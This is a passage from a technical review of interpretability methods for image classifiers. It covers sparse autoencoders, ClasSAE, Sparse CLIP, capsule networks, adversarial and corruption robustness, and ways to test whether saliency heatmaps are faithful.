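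To find out what a unit responds to, Sharma ranked all the patches of the test images by the unit's activation and looked at the top 50. One unit responded mainly to the passenger windows of airliners, and another to the struts between a biplane's wings. These descriptions are approximate. A unit for rear landing gear also responded to engines, and its top 50 patches all showed Boeing 737s, so "part of a Boeing 737" might describe it just as well.

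*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such readings as hypotheses to test by intervention. Sharma tested eight hand-picked units by blurring each unit's top patch and the patches around it. This changed the prediction in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a randomly chosen region. Blurring the top patch alone changed it in only 1.5%.

In the second test, Sharma set the unit to zero and passed the reconstructed activations on to the classifier. This never changed a prediction, even when the unit was set to zero at all 49 positions. It lowered the correct class's score by 0.098 on average, whereas blurring the region lowered it by 4.5. Setting a random unit to zero had almost no effect.

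The blurring test shows that the region matters, but it doesn't isolate the unit's effect. A unit's top patches are usually on the aircraft, while a random region may be mostly sky, which could explain part of the difference. The second test isolates the unit and shows a real but tiny effect. Sharma concludes that the classifier's evidence is spread over many units and positions.

A weak sparsity penalty may also have contributed. Sharma averages the squared error over 768 numbers and the activations over 8,192 units, so the reported weight of 0.01 corresponds to a λ of about 0.0009 in the formula above. A penalty this weak could leave many units active at once, in which case removing one can't change much.

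### What the explanation leaves out

The original classifier loses no accuracy, but the explanation covers only what the autoencoder reconstructs. When the autoencoder works on the vector that a linear classification layer receives, a class's score splits exactly into

score = Σ_j z_j (w·d_j) + w·(x − x̂) + constant

Each term in the sum is one unit's contribution to the class score. If a unit for water has an activation of 3, and w·d_j is 0.5 for the class "waterbird", the unit adds 1.5 to the score for that class. The formula therefore shows whether the classification layer uses a feature, which a picture decoded from the latent vector cannot do. The term w·(x − x̂) is the part of the score that the units do not account for.

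Researchers usually measure this gap by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is the average over inputs and x̄ is the average activation vector. Sharma's autoencoder scored 0.9978 on this measure. But a direction with little variance can still determine the label, as the bill did in the earlier two-feature example.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few image patches in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, had such large activations that a single direction accounted for 96.2% of the variance. The autoencoder left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but it failed to explain 34% of the variance outside that direction.

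A more direct test is to replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure the accuracy again. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) did this with an existing autoencoder for CLIP. CLIP labels an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions that name the classes. With the reconstructions, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5% on ImageNet and from 73.3% to 69.5% on flower species.

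Some of the lost accuracy may come from the sparsity step. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), a linear ImageNet classifier trained on the units of very sparse autoencoders did better when it used the units' values from before the activation function.

Another measure, loss recovered, is the share of the loss increase from zeroing a layer's activations that is avoided by using the reconstructions instead. It can be misleading because it depends on how harmful zeroing is. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), reconstructing one layer recovered 90% and raised the model's loss from 3.41 to 3.50. Reconstructing the next layer recovered 91% but raised the loss to 4.52. Zeroing gave a loss of 4.3 for the first layer and 16.3 for the second.

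Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that a classifier works the same way after its features are replaced with reconstructions. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) used a related sparse method to replace the activations of CLIP's summary token, which represents the whole image. Accuracy was nearly the same or slightly better. Any improvement means that some predictions changed, so researchers should also report how often predictions match before and after the replacement.

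### Penalties that make units more selective

Different sets of units can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so an added penalty can favour sets that are easier to interpret. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) tests two penalties on top-k autoencoders. One shrinks the activations that the top-k step would discard, which trains a unit to stay near zero unless it is among the strongest. The other penalises the sum of the activations divided by their Euclidean norm, which concentrates the activation in fewer units.

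Their main measure is a monosemanticity score, the average similarity between the images that activate a unit, with more weight on strong activations. With the first penalty, 32 active units per image and ImageNet photographs, the results were:

| Encoder | Explained variance: without | Explained variance: with | Monosemanticity: without | Monosemanticity: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.498 | 0.526 |
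| SigLIP2 (also trained on captions) | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.586 | 0.594 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.346 | 0.474 |

The gain is large only for the encoder trained on labels, which is the closest of the three to an ordinary classifier. Jacquier and colleagues chose the penalty's weight to maximise this same score on validation images, as long as reconstruction did not get worse, so a second measure is a useful check. That measure is the share of a unit's activation that came from its most common class, and it rose from 0.417 to 0.553 for the encoder trained on labels.

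The penalties did not add information about the class. On CLIP with 64 active units, linear classifiers trained on the units reached about 82% accuracy with or without either penalty.

The monosemanticity score also depends on the encoder's measure of similarity. If the encoder places gulls and empty lakes close together, a unit that responds to both can score well. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that this score did not correlate with one based on how well a written description predicts a unit's activations.

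### ClasSAE and the cost of class labels

In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) used class labels to shape the units. They kept CLIP frozen and trained autoencoders with 16,384 units on its vectors for ImageNet photographs, with about 380 units active per image. Alongside each autoencoder, they trained a matrix M whose entry M_ic, between 0 and 1, records how strongly unit i is assigned to class c. The entries sum to a fixed total, which allows an average of 40 of the 1,000 classes per unit, so a unit can be assigned to many classes only if others are assigned to fewer.

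The score for class c is roughly the share of the active units that claim it:

s_c = (1/k) Σ_i p_i M_ic

Here k is the number of active units, and p_i is close to 1 for an active unit and close to 0 for the rest. If 190 of 380 active units fully claim "gull", its score is 0.5. The loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + γL_aux + μL_agree

L_aux keeps units from becoming permanently inactive. L_agree is a cross-entropy loss computed from the class scores, and it trains both the matrix and the autoencoder's encoder. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, with no separate classification layer.

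Stępień and colleagues compared three versions of ClasSAE with ordinary sparse autoencoders. They built the matrix for the ordinary ones after training, based on how much more often each unit was active for one class than overall. BatchTopK limits the number of active units across a batch instead of for each image, and the main version of ClasSAE selects units the same way. The "hard" version differs from the main one only in how gradients pass through this selection.

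| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.973 | 0.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each unit) | 0.986 | 67.8% |
| Standard, with the sparsity penalty | 0.899 | 76.0% |
| ClasSAE with shuffled labels | 0.977 | 0.1% |
| ClasSAE, main version | 0.934 | 75.0% |
| ClasSAE, hard version | 0.910 | 78.9% |
| ClasSAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.864 | 79.9% |

Explained variance fell from 0.973 for BatchTopK to 0.934 for the main version, so the unexplained share more than doubled. The control with the same extra loss and matrix but shuffled labels reached 0.977, so the fall comes from the class signal.

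Stępień and colleagues think reconstruction and class separation compete directly at some point, much as they compete for capacity inside a classifier. The three versions of ClasSAE fit this view, because their accuracy rises as explained variance falls. The ordinary autoencoders fit it less well. JumpReLU had the highest explained variance in the table and still reached 67.8% accuracy, while BatchTopK reconstructed almost as well but classified no better than chance.

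The 0.2% accuracy probably reflects how the classes were read from the units more than a lack of class information. Jacquier and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ordinary top-k units, also using a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, and reached about 82% on ImageNet, slightly above the best ClasSAE result. The class loss thus made the labels easier to read from the units, but there is no sign that it made the underlying vectors more informative.

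The main version's matrix also resembled one computed independently from new validation photographs, with a similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.41 for BatchTopK and 0.02 for the shuffled control. But ClasSAE spreads a class over more units than BatchTopK does. Stępień and colleagues switched off the units most closely tied to a class and measured how much more this harmed a detector for that class than detectors for other classes. With 20 units off, ClasSAE scored 0.08 and BatchTopK 0.45; with 600 off, they scored 0.51 and 0.05. A short list of units is therefore less informative about a class in ClasSAE, even though the complete list is more specific to it.

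### Sparse CLIP and training for sparsity from the start

Qin and colleagues argue that a model can become interpretable without losing performance, contrary to a common assumption. They trained a modified CLIP from scratch rather than adding an autoencoder to a finished model. They put a ReLU after the final projection to keep the output values non-negative, and widened the output by a factor of 72, from 768 values to 55,296. The model still learns from a contrastive loss on images and captions, and it has no decoder or reconstruction loss.

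The contrastive loss can produce sparsity without a separate penalty. It pushes apart the vectors of mismatched images and captions, and two vectors without negative numbers have a similarity of zero only if no unit is active in both. Training can therefore lower the loss by turning units off. After training on 2.2 billion image–caption pairs, only about 365 units (0.66%) were active for an image.

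In smaller experiments, adding the ReLU without widening the output reduced accuracy, and widening the output helped only with the ReLU. Imposing sparsity through a penalty or a top-k step also gave lower accuracy, possibly because these methods turned off too many units early in training.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled an earlier classifier) | 67.8% | 71.9% |
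| Average of six general test sets, including these two | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Average of six sets with finer classes | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Finding the image that matches a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Finding the caption that matches an image | 62.7% | 59.9% |

The results show that a model can be extremely sparse and lose little accuracy, but the claim that it loses none is too strong. The gain on the six general sets depends on ImageNet-A. On the other five, ordinary CLIP averages 76.6% and Sparse CLIP averages 76.4%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse model is worse at matching captions because it focuses on the main subject, while captions often mention several. They also acknowledge that the wider output adds 14% more parameters to the image encoder, which could account for some of the gains.

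The measure of interpretability was "clarity", the average similarity between images that activate the same unit. A sparser version of the model scored 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with 0.519 for the existing CLIP autoencoder and 0.485 for a baseline computed from the dataset. That autoencoder is for a smaller CLIP model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for sparsity.

A clearer advantage is that captions activate the same units as images, so words can help name the units. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the model and found that the words that most activated a unit usually matched the images that did. Some units still combined meanings. One responded to both the dog rose and its fruit, and a "British" unit responded to currency, buildings and food.

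### Explaining an existing classifier or training a new one

A sparse autoencoder can explain a classifier that is already in use, including its mistakes. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* found units for land and water backgrounds in Waterbirds. For a linear classifier on those activations, one could calculate how much the water unit adds to the score for "waterbird", then switch the unit off and see whether the prediction changes. An auxiliary loss can't explain the existing classifier, because training with it produces a different one, which may not rely on water backgrounds in the same way.

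An interpretable classifier can compute its decision directly from the parts that people inspect. Sparse CLIP's similarity between an image and a caption is a sum of products, one for each unit, so the units' contributions account for the whole score. The distances in a prototype network also account for its whole score. An autoencoder added afterwards leaves part of the score, w·(x − x̂), unexplained. This remainder can determine the prediction when the class scores are close, even if explained variance is high.

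ClasSAE lies between the two approaches. CLIP stays fixed, but the autoencoder and the matrix together form a new classifier. Its class scores explain its own predictions, not those of another classifier built on the same CLIP vectors.

The units of an autoencoder also depend on the training run. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders from different random starting points on the same DINOv2 activations, using only 512 images. On average, 29% of the units in one autoencoder had a close match in another. The units from one run may therefore be only one of several ways to divide up the same activations.

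Neither approach explains how the earlier layers turn pixels into the features that people inspect. A map of where a unit that responds to water is active can therefore mislead in the same way as a Grad-CAM heatmap, even if the unit's contribution to the score is calculated exactly.

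## Effects on robustness

Researchers use "robustness" for three properties. Corruption robustness is how well accuracy holds under accidental changes to the image, such as noise, blur or a slight rotation. Adversarial robustness is how well accuracy holds under small changes made deliberately to cause an error. Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. An auxiliary loss can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

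### Noise, attacks and stable heatmaps

An attack does far more harm than random noise of the same size. Suppose a linear classifier scores a CIFAR-10 photograph with a weighted sum of its 3,072 pixel values, where the weights are equal in size but differ in sign. An attacker who can change each value by ε changes them all in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by 3,072 times ε times the size of a weight. Random changes of ε mostly cancel out, so they typically shift the score by only √3,072, or about 55, times ε times the size of a weight. A network can therefore cope well with noise and still fail under attack. Attackers of real networks exploit the same effect by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

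The standard defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the most harmful version an attack can find within a limit ε:

L = average over images of max L_class(x + δ, y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

With this method, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reached 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

Stability scores are a separate measure, of how little a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. Arrighi and colleagues tested their heatmaps with random noise of about one brightness level out of 255, so their results don't show how the heatmaps would behave under attack. A stable heatmap also isn't necessarily a good one, since a method that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly stable.

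### Two ways reconstruction might help

An ordinary classifier can rely on any cue that predicts the label, including faint textures that an attacker can alter without anyone noticing. A reconstruction loss makes the encoder keep large features, such as the strokes of a digit, which are harder to alter. The classification layer can then use these features, but it might not. The loss also does not limit how far the latent vector moves when the image changes slightly, because it only compares each training image with its reconstruction.

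Autoencoders are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022) describe attacks in which a small change to the input image makes the decoder output a very different one, although they note that variational autoencoders are harder to attack than classifiers. They trained an autoencoder to keep the latent vectors of attacked and original images close together, which made both the autoencoder and a classifier trained on its latent vectors more robust. The improvement came from training on attacked images, since a reconstruction loss alone had not prevented the attacks.

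A decoder can also help detect altered images. If an attack makes the network label a 7 as a 1, a decoder that redraws the image as a 1 should produce a poor match to the input. The system can then reject the image.

### Capsule networks

Much of the evidence on reconstruction comes from capsule networks, in which each class has its own group of neurons, called a capsule. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a network trained on MNIST in which each digit's capsule outputs a vector of 16 numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that the digit is present, and its direction represents features such as slant and stroke thickness. During training, a decoder reconstructs the image from the correct digit's capsule alone. The squared error, summed over the pixels, has a weight of 0.0005 in the training loss.

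Adding the reconstruction loss to a capsule network lowered its error rate on ordinary test digits from 0.35% to 0.25%. A capsule network labelled 79% of slightly rotated, stretched and shifted digits correctly, compared with 66% for a conventional network, although both got about 99.2% of undistorted digits right. The two networks had entirely different architectures, so this comparison could not show whether the reconstruction loss caused the higher accuracy on distorted digits.

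*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) tested the parts of a capsule network separately. In a simplified capsule network, accuracy on the distorted digits was 93.6% with the reconstruction loss and 93.5% without it. A plain convolutional network with no decoder reached 94.1% once it averaged its last activations over the spatial grid. This averaging, which the conventional network of 2017 lacked, makes a network less sensitive to the digit's position.

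The reconstruction loss raised accuracy on pairs of overlapping digits from 90.2% to 93.3%. But the decoder was trained to reconstruct each digit separately, so the loss also supplied information about which pixels belonged to which digit. The labels don't contain that information, and it may explain the gain.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, used the decoder as a detector. They redrew each image from the capsule of the predicted class and flagged the image if the error exceeded a threshold, which they set so that 5% of unaltered images would also trigger it. They then designed an attack that both fools the classifier and keeps the reconstruction error low. The table shows how often an attack changed the label and escaped detection:

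| Attack and dataset | Capsule network | Conventional network with a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, MNIST | 0% | 0% |
| Attack designed against the detector, MNIST | 37.9% | 70.5% |
| Attack designed against the detector, Fashion-MNIST | 75.5% | 90.0% |
| Attack designed against the detector, SVHN | 97.5% | 99.9% |

The standard attack changed the capsule network's label on 99% of the digits, so the network itself was not robust, but the detector caught every case. The detector caught almost no attacks on images of house numbers (SVHN) when the attacker knew about it.

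Qin and colleagues argue that these rates overstate the failure, because many of the undetected images had come to resemble the attacker's target class and a person might label them the same way. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) had reported the same resemblance with an earlier version of the detector. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on looking at examples rather than counting how often people would agree with the network. Later, *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) found that attacks designed for the capsule architecture lowered its accuracy much further and got more altered images past the detector.

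In Qin and colleagues' results, higher adversarial robustness also came with lower robustness to corruption. The capsule network resisted attacks best, but it mislabelled 12.1% of digits with random noise, compared with 6.7% for the conventional network. With simulated fog, it mislabelled 83.7%, compared with 65.6% for the conventional network, but the detector flagged nearly all of the mistakes under both corruptions. Every network in the study had a decoder, so the differences reflect the capsules and the way the decoder receives its input, not the presence of a reconstruction loss.

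Detection would probably be harder on photographs. Qin and colleagues point out that squared error measures similarity poorly for complex images, and that it seems misguided to reconstruct a whole scene from a description of one object. For example, the capsule for a gull would also have to encode the lake in the photograph.

### Classifying by the best reconstruction

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, gave reconstruction a larger role. They trained a separate variational autoencoder on each digit. To label an image, their model searches each decoder's latent space for the vector that best reconstructs the image, with a penalty for unusual vectors. The search starts from the best of 8,000 random points. The model then chooses the digit with the best score. It doesn't use the encoders when labeling images, because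 an attacker could fool them too.

This design gives a guarantee that ordinary classifiers lack. Leaving the penalty aside, let d₇ and d₁ be the distances from an image to the closest 7 and the closest 1 that the decoders can draw. Changing the image by a vector of length ε changes each distance by at most ε. If d₇ is 3 and d₁ is 5, no change shorter than (5 − 3)/2 = 1, the length of a change that turns one black pixel white, can switch the model's output from 7 to 1. With the penalty included, the guaranteed length averaged 0.69 over the test set, provided that the search always finds the closest match. The attacks that Schott and colleagues tried typically needed a change of length 2.3.

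They limited the attacker in three ways and counted an image as correct only if it survived every attack of that kind. One version of their model first rounds each pixel to black or white:

| Permitted change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Reconstruction model | Reconstruction model with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Total length up to 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
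| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Up to 12 pixels by any amount | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network did well only against the kind of change it had trained on, and did worse than the ordinary network when a few pixels could change completely. The plain reconstruction model had the opposite weakness, with 8% accuracy when every pixel could change a little. Rounding raised this to 77%, but an ordinary network with rounding reached 64% in the same test, so much of the 77% may have little to do with reconstruction.

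Schott and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are hard to compute for their model, which may have given it an unfair advantage over the attacks. They designed an attack specifically for it and released the model for others to test, but could not rule out stronger attacks. In a preliminary experiment, the model also reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. Their results on digits are the best evidence in this report that reconstruction can provide adversarial robustness, but in their model the reconstruction error determines the label. When a reconstruction loss is instead added to a classifier, an ordinary classification layer still determines the label, and an attacker can still fool that layer.

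### Contrastive losses under corruption

Khosla and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifiers on photographs with added noise, blur, simulated weather and compression. Their main score averages the error over many corruptions, scaled so that AlexNet, an early network, gets 100. The supervised contrastive loss lowered this score from 68.6 to 67.2 for a ResNet-50 and from 52.4 to 50.6 for the larger ResNet-200. A second score, which measures how much corruption adds to the error, also improved, so the gain does not come only from better accuracy on clean images. The gain is small compared with the effect of using the larger network, which lowered the main score by about 16 points with either loss.

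Adding a contrastive term to cross-entropy, as in the composite objective, has had larger effects on accuracy for unusual images. In *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2021), a self-supervised contrastive term raised accuracy by 5.2 points on ImageNet-A and by 4.4 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. No contrastive method was best on every measure of robustness.

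The robustness benefit of contrastive training also depends on when the corruption occurs. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) found that contrastively trained encoders usually lost less accuracy than supervised ones when the corruption came after the encoders were trained, but they lost more when researchers scrambled the pixels or patches of the training images.

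### Contrastive losses under attack

Arrighi and colleagues count better adversarial robustness among the known advantages of supervised contrastive training. The evidence is less consistent than that. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, ran a well-matched comparison. They trained every ResNet-50 for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same augmentation, and averaged five runs. The table shows accuracy before and after a strong combination of attacks that could change each colour value by just one level out of 255:

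| Training loss | CIFAR-10: unaltered | CIFAR-10: attacked | CIFAR-100: unaltered | CIFAR-100: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Contrastive without labels | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The supervised contrastive loss improved robustness on CIFAR-10 but slightly reduced it on CIFAR-100. Even its best result is poor, since an invisible change to an image still made the classifier wrong three times out of four.

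Gupta and colleagues attribute the weakness of label-free training to pairs of images that share a class but count as dissimilar. Training pushes these images apart, which spreads each class out and brings its images closer to the boundaries with other classes. With the supervised loss on CIFAR-10, images of different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images of the same class, compared with 1.19 times without labels.

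This account is plausible, but wide gaps between clusters don't guarantee robustness, because an attacker changes pixels, not latent vectors. Doubling every distance in the latent space would double the gaps, but each pixel change would also move the latent vector twice as far. Robustness depends on the size of the gap relative to the encoder's sensitivity, which a contrastive loss does not control. The result for supervised contrastive training on CIFAR-100 fits this objection.

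Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, also found label-free contrastive learning the least robust when training included no attacked images. Adding cross-entropy or the supervised contrastive loss improved robustness. They also compared the networks' activations for clean and attacked images, layer by layer. After ordinary training, these differed clearly, whatever the loss. After adversarial training, they were very similar, and the three kinds of network had also become similar to one another.

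The choice of loss still had some effect on robustness. The most robust networks in these tests began with adversarial training on the label-free contrastive loss, followed by adversarial training of the whole network on labels. Adding the label-based stage changed little for networks that began with the supervised contrastive loss. Contrastive training can therefore be a useful starting point, but it does not replace adversarial training.

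### Why robust networks give more readable explanations

Adversarial training tends to make a network's gradients and counterfactuals look more sensible to people, but it also tends to lower accuracy on unperturbed images. A small example, similar to one Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave in 2019, shows how both effects can have the same cause.

Suppose a classifier must tell gulls from terns. The shape of the bill, coded as +1 for a gull and −1 for a tern, is right in 90% of photographs. There are also 100 faint textures, each of which averages +0.3 for gulls and −0.3 for terns, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. The sign of one texture is right only about 62% of the time, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can turn an average of +0.3 into −0.3, which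 reduces the accuracy of a classifier based on the textures to about 0.1%. The same shift can't reverse the sign of the bill feature, so a classifier based on that sign remains 90% accurate.

| Classifier relies on | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faint textures | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Shape of the bill | 90% | 90% |

Ordinary training tends to produce a classifier that relies on textures, while adversarial training tends to produce one that relies on the bird's bill. The texture classifier's gradient is scattered over the image, and the bill classifier's gradient is concentrated on the bill. The second gradient looks better because the classifier has changed, but both gradients are equally faithful to their classifiers.

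Adversarial training can make a classifier much less accurate on unaltered images. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 0% to 43.9% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92.2% to 79.5%. The attacks changed pixels by up to eight brightness levels.

Robustness also improves counterfactuals, because a gradient search for a counterfactual works much like an adversarial attack. On a robust network, the search has to change the image substantially before the label changes. Attacks on Schott and colleagues' model often produced digits that looked halfway between two classes, which made them reasonable counterfactuals.

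Senthilkumar (2024), in the bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, compared counterfactuals from an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones on MNIST. Each network had a single hidden layer of 128 units. The thesis generated counterfactuals with a search that favours images typical of the new class by the network's own measure, and judged their plausibility by how close they were to the nearest real images of that class. The adversarially trained networks gave more plausible counterfactuals, and plausibility increased with the strength of the attacks used in training. On tabular housing data, the improvement appeared only near the boundary between the classes, so it may not extend far beyond images.

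### Whether robustness explains the gains from auxiliary losses

If robust networks have more readable explanations, an auxiliary loss might improve heatmaps merely by making the network more robust. This may have happened in Arrighi and colleagues' contrastive networks, since Gupta and colleagues found that the same loss gave some adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. But that gain was far smaller than the one from adversarial training, and it disappeared on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. Arrighi and colleagues' heatmaps improved on both of their datasets, including the one with 50 classes, so adversarial robustness is unlikely to account for all of the improvement.

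Robustness to missing pixels is a more serious possibility because it affects the scores directly. It worsens a network's result in pixel flipping but improves it in Gautam and colleagues' masking test of ProtoVAE, where a network that tolerates missing pixels would do well even with a poor heatmap. This could explain part of ProtoVAE's advantage over ProtoPNet, but ProtoVAE did better when pixels were added in order of importance, which is some evidence that its heatmaps are better.

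Arrighi and colleagues did not report their networks' accuracy under corruption or attack, so their results can't show whether this explanation is right. One could test it by training a cross-entropy network with noise, masked images or mild attacks until it is as robust as the contrastive network, and then comparing their heatmaps. If the heatmaps were equally good, the improvement could still be real, as it is for the classifier that relies on the bill, but a developer could get it from robust training without a contrastive loss.

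## Whether the gain in interpretability is real

Researchers who report that an auxiliary loss made a classifier more interpretable can mean that its latent clusters are neater, or that its explanations look better or score higher on an automatic measure. They can also mean that the explanations are more faithful, or that people predict the classifier's answers better. A user deciding when to rely on the classifier needs these last two improvements, and the others don't guarantee them.

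### What each kind of improvement leaves open

If every waterbird in a dataset is photographed against water, a classifier that relies only on the water can still get a perfect silhouette score. A user who assumed the classifier recognised the birds would wrongly expect it to classify a duck in a forest correctly.

Attractive heatmaps are no better evidence. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared heatmaps for an ImageNet classifier with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. For some heatmap methods, the two looked strikingly similar. An outline of a bird looks like a convincing explanation because the viewer already knows that the bird matters.

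Among the automatic scores, the share of a heatmap that falls on the object measures only plausibility. Scores based on removing pixels come closer to measuring faithfulness, but they also have flaws.

An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict what the classifier will do. A complete list of a network's weights, for example, is faithful but useless to a person. Prototype networks have a milder form of this problem. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the most activated prototypes an explanation must list to guarantee the prediction. For ProtoPNet, the average was 99 on pets, 199 on flowers and 314 on birds, whereas a typical ProtoPNet explanation shows about ten. The guarantee allows for the worst case among the unlisted prototypes, so a shorter list may usually be enough, but ten prototypes are far from a full account of the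 decision.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three evaluated the method only with examples, and one in five tested it with users. The review proposes judging explanations on twelve properties instead of a single scale. Among these, correctness means faithfulness, and coherence is close to plausibility. Other properties include completeness, compactness, continuity and consistency between models trained on the same data.

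These properties can conflict, since a more compact explanation usually leaves more out. Researchers can also choose which ones to report. Arrighi and colleagues tested five and left out consistency, arguing that equally accurate networks often learn different features. That is a fair reason not to expect consistency, but users would still want to know whether retraining the network changes the explanations they get.

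### Removing parts of the image

Pixel flipping has to replace the removed pixels, for example with grey patches. The classifier's output may then fall because the altered image differs from the training images, rather than because the removed pixels supported the classification.

When a test removes part of an image, what replaces it can change the result a great deal. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested classifiers that attribute some of the evidence for a bird's species to each of its parts. They removed a part and measured how much evidence the classifier still attributed to it. For PDiscoFormer, which discovers the parts without annotations, the evidence was 66% of its original value when they painted the part in the average colour, 63% when they used noise, and 108% when they blurred it.

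Tests that remove pixels from images of handwritten digits usually replace them with black, which is also the background colour. Blackening the gap that distinguishes a 5 from a 6 therefore leaves the image unchanged, so the test cannot show that the gap mattered. Retraining the classifier on images with pixels removed ensures that it has been trained on the kind of image used in the test, but the retrained network is a different classifier and may use evidence that the original did not use.

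Tomczyk and colleagues also tried a stricter test. Because the activations over a wing can contain information from elsewhere in the image, they encoded each explained region with all the other patches absent and measured accuracy on 200 bird species. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction:

| Classifier | Whole image | Regions encoded separately | Separately, after retraining |
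|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, transformer version | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

All three explanations therefore leave out evidence from elsewhere in the image. The middle column overstates how much they leave out, because isolated regions are as unfamiliar to these networks as grey patches are. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points at first but only 4 after retraining, so most of its initial drop may have come from the unfamiliar input rather than from information missing in the parts.

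Tomczyk and colleagues then built a classifier that encodes each part separately and adds up one term for each part and each pair of parts. It reached 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the same network without the restriction. The effect it assigned to a part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual effect of removing that part, while no earlier method exceeded 0.34. Its design makes a high correlation likely, because removing one part can't alter the terms for the others. This is a real advantage, but it comes from restricting what each term can depend on, not from an auxiliary loss.

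### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks that need no replacement pixels. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that hardly changes in these tests can't be explaining what the original network learned.

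Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps barely changed even when every layer had random weights.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values produced heatmaps that still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the correlation between the signed values had fallen to zero almost at once. The outline survives because the multiplication copies the image into the heatmap. The effect is particularly strong on MNIST because the black background has a value of zero, so only the digit can show up.

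A method can pass these checks and still produce unfaithful heatmaps. Grad-CAM passed, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it can highlight a strip of the image that the network cannot use. The check is even less informative when the network was trained with a loss on the heatmap. Randomizing the weights would destroy the shape that the loss trained into the heatmap, so the heatmap would change whether or not it had been faithful.

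A failed sanity check can also be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the images. Each picture in its experiments contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. Guided backpropagation also passed the check on these pictures. When a picture contains only one object, two heatmaps may look alike because there is little else to highlight.

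### Pictures with known causes

Synthetic images give researchers more control. FunnyBirds, a dataset that Robin Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, consists of computer-drawn birds with removable parts. Researchers can remove a wing without leaving a hole in the image, as cutting it out of a photograph would. If the training set also contains incomplete birds, the new image is not unusual. Researchers can then compare the importance that an explanation assigns to each part with the effect of removing that part on the classifier's output.

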